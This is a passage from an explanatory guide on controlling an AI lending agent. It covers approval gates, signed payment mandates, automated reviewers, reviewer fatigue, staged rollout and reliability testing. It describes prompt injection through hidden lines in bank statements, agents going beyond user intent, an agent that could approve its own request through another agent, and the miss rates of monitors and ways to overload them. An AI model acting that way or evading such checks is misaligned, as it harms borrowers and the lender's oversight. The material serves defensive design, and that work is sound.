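2. The agent starts a new session that contains only the application number, and requests the standard offer letter for it. It can't open the bank statements from this session, so a hidden line in them has no effect here.
3. An ordinary program fills in the amount, rate and address from the lending system. The agent doesn't type any of them.
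4. The policy enforcement point checks the schedule and reserves $9,500.
5. The program holds the letter for 30 minutes, then sends it.

By this point the agent contributes almost nothing, and the lender may reasonably let the ordinary program send offers by itself. An agent is more useful for messages that vary, such as replies to applicants' questions. For those, the lender can give the agent a tool that saves drafts and keep the sending tool for staff.

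The 30-minute hold is useful only if a person or a program checks the letters during that time. Software could compare the day's offers with a normal day's and stop the queue if the number doubles or every letter goes to the same address.

Payments need a stricter separation of duties, because a payment is harder to take back than a letter. Banks commonly require one person to prepare a payment and another to release it. At the lender, the agent can prepare the payment and a clerk can release it after checking the account against the signed agreement. A second agent is a poor substitute for the clerk if it reads the same documents, because text that deceives the first agent may also deceive the second.

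Agents can also pay twice by mistake. Suppose the lender's program sends a payment of $9,500 and the connection drops before the bank replies. The payment may have gone through, but the agent gets an error and tries again. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and refuse to pay again. The lender's program should derive the key from the loan number. If the model generated a new key for each attempt, the bank would treat the retry as a separate payment.

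### An older model of prior approval

US brokers have long had to decide which messages to customers a supervisor must read before they are sent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, sorts written messages by audience in its Rule 2210. A message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor generally has to approve it before the firm first uses it. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm must supervise but doesn't always have to approve in advance.

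The lender can use the same approach, even though it isn't a broker and the rule doesn't apply to it. A compliance officer approves each template once, and the approval covers every letter made from it until somebody changes the wording. This takes far less work than approving each letter and catches errors that would otherwise reach thousands of people.

An agent that words each email differently doesn't fit this division well. It could make the same false claim about early repayment to 500 borrowers in 500 wordings, and each email would look like correspondence. The lender should treat claims about prices, fees and eligibility as if they were going to everyone, and let the agent make them only in approved sentences.

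For the rest of each message, the lender can read a sample. If 2% of the agent's replies contain a promise that it shouldn't have made, a random sample of 50 finds at least one of them about 64% of the time:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

A sample of 150 raises this to about 95%. Sampling helps the lender fix the agent, but it doesn't undo the promises customers have already received.

### Signed mandates for payments

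The lender's own systems can verify that Ruiz approved a loan, but an outside shop can't verify that she asked an agent to buy something. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, is meant to solve this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines checkout mandates, which cover what the agent may buy, and payment mandates, which cover how it may pay. Either type can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one final basket.

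Suppose the lender's office manager wants ten headsets once the price falls below $100 each, and doesn't want to watch for it herself:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They name the headset, two acceptable shops, a maximum of $1,000 and an expiry date.
2. A trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows her these limits. She confirms with a fingerprint, and it signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
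3. The price falls. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the items and the total.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates that refer to this exact basket.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the closed payment mandate against the manager's limits. If it passes, the provider issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the basket against the open checkout mandate and starts the payment.
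7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this basket. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

If the manager is present for the purchase, she sees the final basket and approves it directly. A shop that can't tell whether a basket fits her limits can require her to come back and confirm, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

The main strength of this design is that companies, rather than the agent, check the limits using ordinary code. A prompt injection might persuade the agent to buy from a fraudulent shop, but the credential provider would refuse to pay a shop that isn't on the manager's list. The documentation also defines limits on repeated payments, including a total budget. Whoever enforces the budget has to track earlier payments, for the same reason the lender has to track its daily total.

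Some gaps remain. To prevent double spending, the specification forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful buyer would want the credential provider to check for reuse as well. A mandate also can't correct a mistake that the user signs. If the agent drafts a limit of $10,000 and the manager approves it without reading it, the shop has strong evidence that she agreed. The specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes or how one agent could pass a mandate to another.

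AP2 is also still changing. Its April 2026 documentation described three types of mandate, which version 0.2 replaced with two. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance is now writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard contributed. The alliance's chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 defining consent and Verifiable Intent recording it as evidence.

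Adoption of the protocol seems limited. *AP2* (2026), a July assessment by the software company Lumar, describes it as being in early pilots. Other protocols exist, and Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make them compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, took comments on its own framework until 30 September (Biometric Update, *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*).

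None of these protocols specifies who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. Those wouldn't help the lender when it pays out loans by bank transfer, and AP2 lists real-time bank transfers as future work. But the lender can copy the design in its own systems. The clerk can sign each payment on a screen the agent doesn't control, and the payment service can check her signature along with the amount and account in the token.

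## Requiring human approval while the agent works

The clerk's check of each loan payment before the money leaves is an approval gate. If the lender required approval for everything its agent does, officers would spend their days clicking through requests, nearly all of them harmless. The lender therefore has to choose which actions to hold for approval, and it needs to know how often reviewers notice a bad one.

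### Sorting actions into allow, ask and forbid

Whether the policy enforcement point should allow an action, hold it for a person or refuse it depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the lender could undo it, and whether the action departs from what the agent normally does. Suppose Helen Brandt's manager has agreed to let the agent send offers. The lender's list might then look like this:

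| Action | Harm and reversibility | Default | What changes the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a recommendation | An officer reads it before deciding | Allow | Nothing |
| Ask an applicant for a missing page | Minor, and a second letter can correct it | Allow | Ask if the agent has already written this week |
| Send an offer of up to $10,000 | The applicant may accept before anyone sees a mistake | Allow | Ask if the address changed in the past 14 days |
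| Send an offer of $10,000 to $25,000 | The same, with more money at stake | Ask | Forbid if no officer has approved the loan |
| Pay out a loan | The money may be gone within minutes | Ask | Forbid if the account differs from the signed agreement |
| Send a credit report to an outsider | Nobody can undo the disclosure | Forbid | Nothing |

The lender needs the "forbid" category because people approve things they shouldn't. A hurried officer might say yes if the system asked whether to email a credit report to a stranger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar category for the company's coding agent. The agent's automated reviewer should never approve sending code or passwords outside, so a user who wants to do this must switch to another mode or run the command herself.

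Other suppliers also offer more than a yes-or-no prompt. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences and refuses some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, a person has to watch it work. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back so that a person can change its details. At the lender, that would let an officer correct a wrong date without rejecting the whole letter.

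Reasonable people will sort some actions differently. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers, who each rated the same 125 actions by a coding agent. The cautious reviewer rated 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more than these simulated ones, but the lender should still settle its list in advance rather than leave the choice to whoever is reviewing at the time.

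### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

error probability × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of review

Suppose 1% of offers contain an error, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, and a review costs $5, or six minutes of an officer's time at $50 an hour. For an error that would cost $2,000, the review is worth more than it costs:

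0.01 × $2,000 × 0.60 = $12

For an error that would cost $200, it isn't:

0.01 × $200 × 0.60 = $1.20

The break-even loss is about $833. The lender should also count the harm a review can do. If officers wrongly hold 1% of sound offers and each delay costs $100 in lost business, each review costs about $1 more.

Error rates can vary widely between actions, which an average doesn't show. If one in five offers to a recently changed address is fraudulent or wrong, reviewing one is worth $24 even when the loss is only $200. The list is therefore stricter about unusual actions than about ordinary ones of the same size.

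The value of a review also depends on the chance of catching an error. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the break-even loss rises to $2,500, and the review that was worth $12 is now worth $4, so the lender would lose money on it.

### Where the test doesn't apply

Where the law requires a person to consider a decision, as Article 22 of the GDPR can, the lender has to have a person review it regardless of the calculation's result. The calculation also counts only the lender's losses, not those of a wrongly refused applicant, who may pay more to borrow elsewhere.

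Irreversible actions need a separate rule too. The example lender should require approval for any payment that it could neither recover nor afford to lose. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a fault sends $5 million to the wrong account. A review with a 60% chance of catching the error is worth only $3, so the test wouldn't require one. But the lender might not survive the loss, and it couldn't estimate such a small risk from a few thousand past payments.

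### Designing the gate

An approval gate protects the lender only if the action the approver sees is the one that happens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action shown and the action taken can differ. The agent might also describe its action inaccurately. If it writes the approval request, a hidden line in a bank statement can lead it to call a suspicious offer "routine offer, all checks complete". Software outside the agent should therefore write the request from the tool call awaiting approval.

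An approval prompt has to give details that a person can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but the user who approves it authorises whatever code is in that file.

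For an offer of $18,000, the second officer, Lee, might see this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Email a loan offer |
| Recipient | Grace Osei, at the address on application 51877 |
| Amount and terms | $18,000 over four years at 9.7% |
| Data leaving the lender | Offer letter and standard agreement only |
| Source | Loan approved by Dana Ruiz on 14 June 2027 at 11:20; rate from the lender's table |
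| Unusual | Applicant changed her address two days ago |
| Expires | 14 June 2027 at 16:00 |

The "unusual" entry is there because the information an approver needs may lie outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out. Lee would see nothing wrong with the offer without knowing about the new address.

The gate works in six steps:

1. The policy enforcement point holds the tool call and computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if any detail does.
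2. An ordinary program builds the request from the held call and the lender's records.
3. Lee logs in with credentials that no agent can use, then approves or refuses.
4. The system attaches his approval to that fingerprint. The approval works once and expires at 16:00.
5. Just before sending, the policy enforcement point computes the fingerprint again and checks that the loan is still open. If the amount, recipient or attachment has changed, or Osei has withdrawn, the approval lapses.
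6. If nobody answers by the deadline, the system refuses the action.

The system should treat an unanswered request as refused, because otherwise an agent could gain approval by sending a request when reviewers are away, such as on a Friday evening. This will delay some good offers, so the system should alert a deputy if the reviewer hasn't answered within an hour or two. The lender must also prevent the agent from approving its own request through another agent that it controls or can influence.

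Payment approvals need the same precision. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an unfinished proposal for an internet standard, argues that neither a computed instruction nor a valid login authorizes a payment. It limits each authorization to one amount, one account, one beneficiary, one payment route and one period. A clerk's approval to pay Osei $18,000 today would then not authorize paying anyone else, or paying her again tomorrow.

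### Singapore's SAFR framework

A group of financial and technology firms has worked out a similar design with the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which published it on 3 July 2026 as *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components, which share a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Osei's offer would pass through them as follows:

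1. **Agent identity.** The system matches the request to a registered agent before it considers anything else.
2. **Controls repository.** This is the firm's rulebook, which combines its own policies with regulations, product rules and customers' instructions. For this offer, it would supply the $10,000 limit.
3. **Disposition engine.** This component checks the action against those rules and chooses to deny it, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or observe it. Here it would escalate the offer to Lee.
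4. **Audit log.** The system records the decision in a log that it can add to but not rewrite.

Fintech News Singapore reports a fourth option beyond the lender's three, "observe", which lets the action go ahead but flags it for monitoring. This would suit $200 errors, which don't justify a $5 review each but could add up if the agent kept making them.

Firms can connect SAFR by having the agent produce a governance record before each action, or by having a gateway intercept the calls an existing agent sends. The gateway looks safer for approvals because it works from the call itself rather than the agent's description. A firm that uses the agent's own record should compare every field with the call before showing the record to anyone.

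The paper's use cases cover payments and treasury operations, wealth management, and client engagement. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In the other two areas, they assess documents or draft material for staff. The examples come from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. The actions SAFR is meant to control include approving credit applications, but none of these use cases is about lending.

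SAFR has no regulatory force. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation and doesn't anticipate future rules. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS grew into expectations. This is the law firm's prediction, not MAS's. A Singapore lender could still use SAFR's four components as a checklist when it builds or buys a gate.

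### How people use approval prompts

The best data on approvals come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to prompt users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's August 2026 article reports 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. To test this more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

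The testers were working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it announced that automated review would replace manual prompts by default. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain without some loss of attention.

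People also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. For people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

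That interpretation is plausible, though some users may just have been changing a default they disliked. Interrupting an agent also works better for coding than for payments. A programmer who stops the agent a minute late can usually restore the old file, but by then a payment may already have gone through.

### Automated reviewers

Anthropic replaces most approval prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files or editing those within the project. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on the rest and reasons at length only about those it would block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent therefore can't use explanations to get an action approved, and instructions hidden in a document don't reach the reviewer directly.

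In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The quick filter alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

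When dangerous actions are rare, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. The reviewer would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A person checking the blocked actions would find that five out of six were harmless, and might get used to overruling the reviewer.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up some proposed code changes, and the reviewer treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. At the lender, a model could similarly treat "sort out Hale's file" as permission to send him an offer. The lender's gate avoids this by checking for Ruiz's recorded approval of the loan, instead of having a model infer it from a conversation.

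The automated reviewer did better in the August experiment, blocking 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. If human approvers are that inattentive, adding them after a good automated check achieves almost nothing.

Other tests show that the score depends heavily on the cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in a stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios about managing live systems. Many risky actions never reached the reviewer because they were file edits, which the fixed rules allow. In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded with the reviewer on. But with all permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer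 accounts for little of that result.

Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. It made automated review the default for individual and small-team plans in August and was extending it to most of its apps in October. Business customers had to opt in at first, but Anthropic planned to make automated review their default too, after notifying administrators. An organisation that relies on manual prompts in a supplier's product should lock that setting, or a software update could remove the approval step.

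### From coding to lending and payments

The percentages from coding probably don't apply to a lender. A programmer may answer hundreds of prompts a day, some about commands that are hard to read. If the lender makes 700 offers a month and about half exceed $10,000, its officers release around 16 a day, and each request has a few fields that they can compare with a record. Mistakes in code are also often reversible, so it may be sensible for a programmer to accept some risk in order to work faster. Anthropic cautions that its findings from Claude Code may not generalise to other fields.

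The decline in attention probably carries over, because it depends more on repetition than on the subject matter. The closest evidence is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

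People who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each request and blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time. In a second group, a model screened the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to a person. It passed on all seven, but people blocked them only 53.9% of the time. An automated reviewer can therefore send the right cases to a person and still achieve little, because the person may approve them.

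Nobody in the study lost real money, and some participants may have wanted the extra help. Most of them, for instance, approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The study measured whether people stop an agent that does too much, so the lender will have to test its own officers to learn whether they spot a wrong interest rate.

### Why more approvals can mean less safety

If reviewers tire, asking them to approve more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan modelled a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, after which her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. When the simulated system sent her 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent her all of them.

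Turan presents this as a result of the model, since no real person took part. If reviewers get steadily worse, too many requests are bound to do harm at some point. The lender can't learn from the simulation where that point is, but the simulation does show that it is a mistake to apply the break-even test to one action at a time. A $5 review of a minor letter may cost more than $5 if it leaves an officer less alert for the next payment.

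The simulation also covered an attacker who submits many harmless requests before a bad one. The lender could face this if a fraudster filed dozens of small applications on the same morning. It should limit how many requests each officer receives in an hour and hold the rest in a queue. It should never release queued requests automatically, because a fraudulent application could then go through without review.

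### Approving actions, plans or rules

Requiring a person to approve each action works best when there are few actions, each could do serious harm, and the relevant facts fit on one screen. Loan payments meet all three conditions. A clerk can check the amount and account against the signed agreement, and can see recent changes, such as the applicant's death, that a rule written months earlier might not cover.

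Approving a whole plan suits tasks whose steps make sense only together. Suppose a printing fault gave 120 borrowers the wrong early repayment fee. The agent proposes to find their accounts, fill in a compliance-approved correction letter for each, and send the letters. An officer who reads the plan may notice that 15 of the borrowers have already repaid and need a refund instead. She would probably miss this if she answered 120 separate prompts.

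Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may more often be wrong or differ from the approach the user prefers. A plan only describes the work, and the agent may depart from it after reading something new. The lender should therefore turn the approved plan into permissions that cover only that letter, those borrowers and that day, and hold any other action for approval.

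Approving rules in advance is the only practical choice for frequent, low-value actions. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that institutions already delegate this way, by agreeing to rules instead of every decision. They use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions the rules allow. In their example, an agent may rebook an employee's travel if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. The agent acts when a request is inside the envelope, asks when it is near the boundary, and must escalate or stop when it is outside.

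Their proposal also requires more certainty for more serious actions. If the agent is 95% sure that a fare is within the limit, that might be enough to hold a seat but not to buy a ticket. The paper is conceptual and does not test a deployed system, but the argument for rules is strong because an accountable person can write them without time pressure, test them on past cases, and have software apply them equally strictly to every action.

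Yan's third group shows how this can fail. Its participants wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. The reason is unclear, though writing rules may have made them feel protected. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison.

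Brandt should therefore choose "ask" only when the officer will know something that a rule can't use. If an officer would only compare the amount with a limit, software should do it. If he might recognise that an applicant's new address belongs to a known fraudster, the system should ask him.

### Auditing the approvers

The lender can measure how well its gate works by planting errors in the approval queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this because a missed error is direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has declined. A planted request might have two digits of the interest rate swapped, another customer's address or the wrong attachment. The policy enforcement point must be able to identify the fake requests and block them even if someone approves them.

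Officers should know that the lender plants errors, but not when. Ten a month among about 350 offers would be enough to start. If officers catch six of the first ten, their true catch rate could be from 31% to 83%. After five months, 30 catches out of 50 would narrow this range to between 46% and 72%. The lender should judge the gate by the officers' combined results, since each officer will see too few planted errors to be scored fairly.

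Refusal rates help the lender interpret these results. If 1% of genuine offers are faulty and an officer refuses only 0.2% of all offers, he is catching at most a fifth of the faulty ones. A high refusal rate doesn't show that he is catching them, because he may be refusing sound offers. The lender should have a colleague recheck a sample of his refusals as well as his approvals.

Review times can show that an officer approved something too quickly to have considered it. An officer who releases an $18,000 offer in three seconds hasn't read seven fields. Long times are harder to interpret, because the officer may have left the window open while on the phone. It is more useful to compare review times and error detection in the first and last hours of a shift. If reviews get shorter and officers miss more planted errors late in the day, the lender should reduce the queue or change shifts before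 blaming anyone.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating people between tasks, including between doing the same task with and without AI. It advises against letting people approve output they benefit from. At the lender, an officer who earns a bonus for each completed loan shouldn't release offers. The paper also suggests checking whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire, since that might encourage them to skip the details. A fixed approval form mostly removes this risk.

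### Ten faulty offers

Suppose ten of the lender's next 1,000 offers, about six weeks' worth, are faulty, and each fault would cost $2,000. If officers review every offer and catch 60% of the faults, four faulty offers reach applicants, compared with eight if they catch 20%.

The lender could instead have software flag the 100 most unusual offers and send only those to officers. Suppose these include six of the ten faulty ones. With a tenth of the work, officers might keep catching 60% of what they see:

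| Gate | Faulty offers sent | Loss prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 offers, 60% caught | 4 | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| All 1,000 offers, 20% caught | 8 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 100 flagged offers, 60% caught | 6.4 on average | $7,200 | $500 |

Reviewing every offer prevents the most loss, but only if officers stay alert through all 100 hours of review. If they catch only 20% of the faulty offers, the lender spends more on reviews than it saves, and more faulty offers go out than if officers had reviewed only the flagged ones.

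The share of planted errors that officers catch will show which row applies to the lender. If officers catch 60%, reviewing the other 900 offers costs $4,500 and prevents another $4,800 of losses, a net saving of only $300. The $10,000 threshold in the lender's schedule is a crude way to choose which offers officers review, because a $6,000 offer to a new address may be riskier than an ordinary $15,000 one. After a few months of results, Brandt's manager could replace it with a rule based on both the size of each offer and how unusual it is.

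## Testing the agent and widening its access in stages

Letting most small offers go out without review makes sense only if the agent rarely gets them wrong, and the lender has no record of its error rate when it is first deployed. The usual approach is to give the agent a few tasks, measure the results, and then give it more. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, the most secure tools or lower-risk internal systems.

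### Seven stages

The lender could use the stages below. A serious error here means an offer with the wrong terms or sent to the wrong recipient, a disclosure to the wrong person, or access to another customer's file. A wrong recommendation that an officer can still correct doesn't count.

| Stage | Permission added | Evidence required to enter | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Process invented applications with copies of the real tools | A stated purpose and a list of tools | The assessor, under a standing approval |
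| Past cases | Read a set of closed files | No forbidden tool call succeeds on synthetic data | Brandt and the data owner |
| Live cases, outputs withheld | Read new applications; only testers see the results | At most 5% wrong recommendations on 200 closed files | Brandt and the data owner |
| Read-only use | Show officers each applicant's income and debts | No serious error in 300 live cases | Brandt |
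| Drafts | Recommend approval or refusal, and draft letters | At most 5% wrong recommendations on live cases | Brandt |
| Capped actions | Send five offers a day of up to $10,000 each | No serious error in 1,000 drafts | Brandt's manager |
| Wider actions | Send up to $150,000 of offers a day | No serious error in 300 sent offers | Brandt's manager |

Closed files usually contain the officer's decision and documents that arrived late. Testers have to remove both, or the agent can copy the answer. Testers also can't tell from closed files whether a refusal was right, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

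Engineers call the third stage shadow mode. Officers decide live applications as usual without seeing the agent's recommendations, and testers later compare those recommendations with the officers' decisions. A senior officer settles the disagreements without knowing which answer was the agent's. Shadow mode doesn't affect the outcome of any application, but the model's supplier still receives applicants' bank statements, so the lender needs the same data controls as in full use. The lender also has to replace any tool that changes something with one that only records the request.

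The only accuracy evidence in Brandt's approval record was the trial on closed files, so the lender went straight from testing the agent on past cases to having it write drafts. At 45 to 50 applications per working day, the lender could have collected 300 live cases in under two weeks.

### What to test besides correct answers

IMDA lists four things to test: whether the agent completes the task, whether it follows the organisation's procedures, whether it calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and how it copes with errors and unusual cases. At the lender, these tests could include:

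| Behaviour | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool calls | Leave an employer's address out of one file and put it in another customer's record | The agent tries to open the other record |
| Disclosure | Put an invented fact in a credit report, then ask about the applicant as a clerk who may not see the report | The fact appears in the answer |
| Limits | Request offers of $10,000 and $10,001, then two at once when the daily cap has room for one | The system releases more than the limit allows |
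| Stopping when unsure | Mix files with missing or contradictory pages among complete ones | The agent recommends anyway, or sends back complete files |
| Faults | Cut the connection while the agent is fetching a credit report | The agent carries on without the report |
| Consistency | Run the same file ten times | The recommendation changes |

Testers should count attempted violations separately from successful ones. If the agent tries to open another customer's record and the policy enforcement point blocks it, the control has worked but the agent has still misbehaved. Frequent attempts mean that the lender is relying on a single piece of software to prevent a breach.

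The test of whether the agent stops when it should must include both applications it should send back and applications it should make a recommendation on, because an agent that sent back every application would never make a wrong recommendation but would be useless.

Ordinary code can grade most of these tests, because a tool call either breaks a rule or doesn't. Grading the agent's written reasons requires a person or another model. IMDA notes that organisations already use models to evaluate agents at scale. The lender should have an officer regrade a sample, since a model may make the same mistakes as the agent.

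### Success over repeated runs

If a lender's agent might approve or refuse the same application depending on the day it read the file, a refused applicant would have a fair complaint, and the lender would struggle to explain the decision. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises several well-known agent benchmarks for reporting only single runs under ideal conditions.

A stricter measure, called pass^k, counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all k runs. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting any given file right. It gets that file right four times in a row only 66% of the time:

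0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Another agent might get 90% of files right every time and the rest wrong every time. Its average is the same, but its pass^4 is 90%. The lender can look for what the failed files have in common and send files like them to officers.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to simulated customer support at a bank. Its benchmark, τ-Banking, has 97 tasks and about 700 documents describing the bank's products and rules. The average task requires about 19 of these documents and between nine and ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. Software grades each run by comparing the final state of the bank's database with the correct one.

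In the March 2026 results, the best system completed 25.5% of tasks on a single run, and no system completed more than 13.4% on all four runs. If every task had been equally hard, the best system would have completed only about 0.4% on all four. The agents were therefore fairly reliable on a few tasks and almost always failed on many others.

Scores have since doubled. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores don't include a pass^4 figure, so they don't show whether agents have improved as much at completing the same task repeatedly.

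### Why the lender still needs its own cases

A benchmark score can help the lender choose a model, but it shouldn't be the basis for approving an agent. The bank in τ-Banking is invented, and its rules cause much of the difficulty. Even when Shi and colleagues gave agents the necessary documents directly, the best one completed only 39.7% of tasks. The lender's agent applies a short list of criteria to three kinds of document, so it may do far better, but it could also fail on a local bank's statement format that no benchmark includes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that most organisations run on internal knowledge that models were never trained on.

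The grading also misses some of what the lender cares about most. An agent that viewed an unrelated customer's account before reaching the right answer would still pass, because it would leave the database in the correct final state.

The customers are simulated too. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which examines an earlier benchmark in the same family, calls simulated users unreliable stand-ins for real ones. Real applicants sometimes send blurred photographs, change their minds or lie.

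### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent handles n cases without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the test would have turned up at least one serious error more than 95% of the time. For the lender's 1,000 applications a month, the results are:

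| Clean cases | Upper bound | Serious errors this allows | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 a month | 6 days |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a month | 9 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a month | 3 months |
| 36,000 | 0.008% | 1 a year | 3 years |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but a team that finds no serious errors in 300 cases has not ruled out ten serious errors a month.

Offers accumulate more slowly than applications. At five a day, the agent needs 60 working days to send 300, and well over two years to send 3,000. The lender can't reasonably wait that long, so Brandt's manager has to decide on weaker evidence. After 300 clean offers, he can be fairly confident that letting the agent send all 350 small offers each month would cause no more than three or four serious errors a month. At $2,000 each, those errors would cost about $7,000 a month at worst, which he can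 weigh against the time saved.

One serious error in 300 cases raises the upper bound on the serious error rate to about 1.6%, and the team can't discard the failed case and keep counting. If the team fixes the agent, the count starts again because the earlier cases tested the old version.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the bound becomes 3/(0.6 × n), or 5/n, so finding no serious errors in 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 1.7%.

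### When cases aren't independent

Running 30 files ten times each doesn't produce 300 independent cases. The repeated runs show how much the agent's results vary on those 30 files, but they show little about how it will handle the next applicant's file.

Errors can also come in groups. Suppose the agent either reads a bank's statement format correctly every time or misreads it every time. If the 300 test files came from 12 banks, the lender has tested only 12 formats. Even if the agent read all 12 correctly, it could still misread about 22% of formats, and one of those might belong to a bank with hundreds of applicants.

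Test cases must also resemble future ones. A clean record from March may not hold in January, when statements are full of holiday spending and annual bonuses. The formula doesn't apply to attackers, because someone who finds a hidden instruction that works will deliberately use it again, so the lender needs the adaptive attack tests as well.

### Changes that void the evidence

Brandt's record lists changes that void her approval. The lender also needs to know which tests to repeat after each one.

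| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
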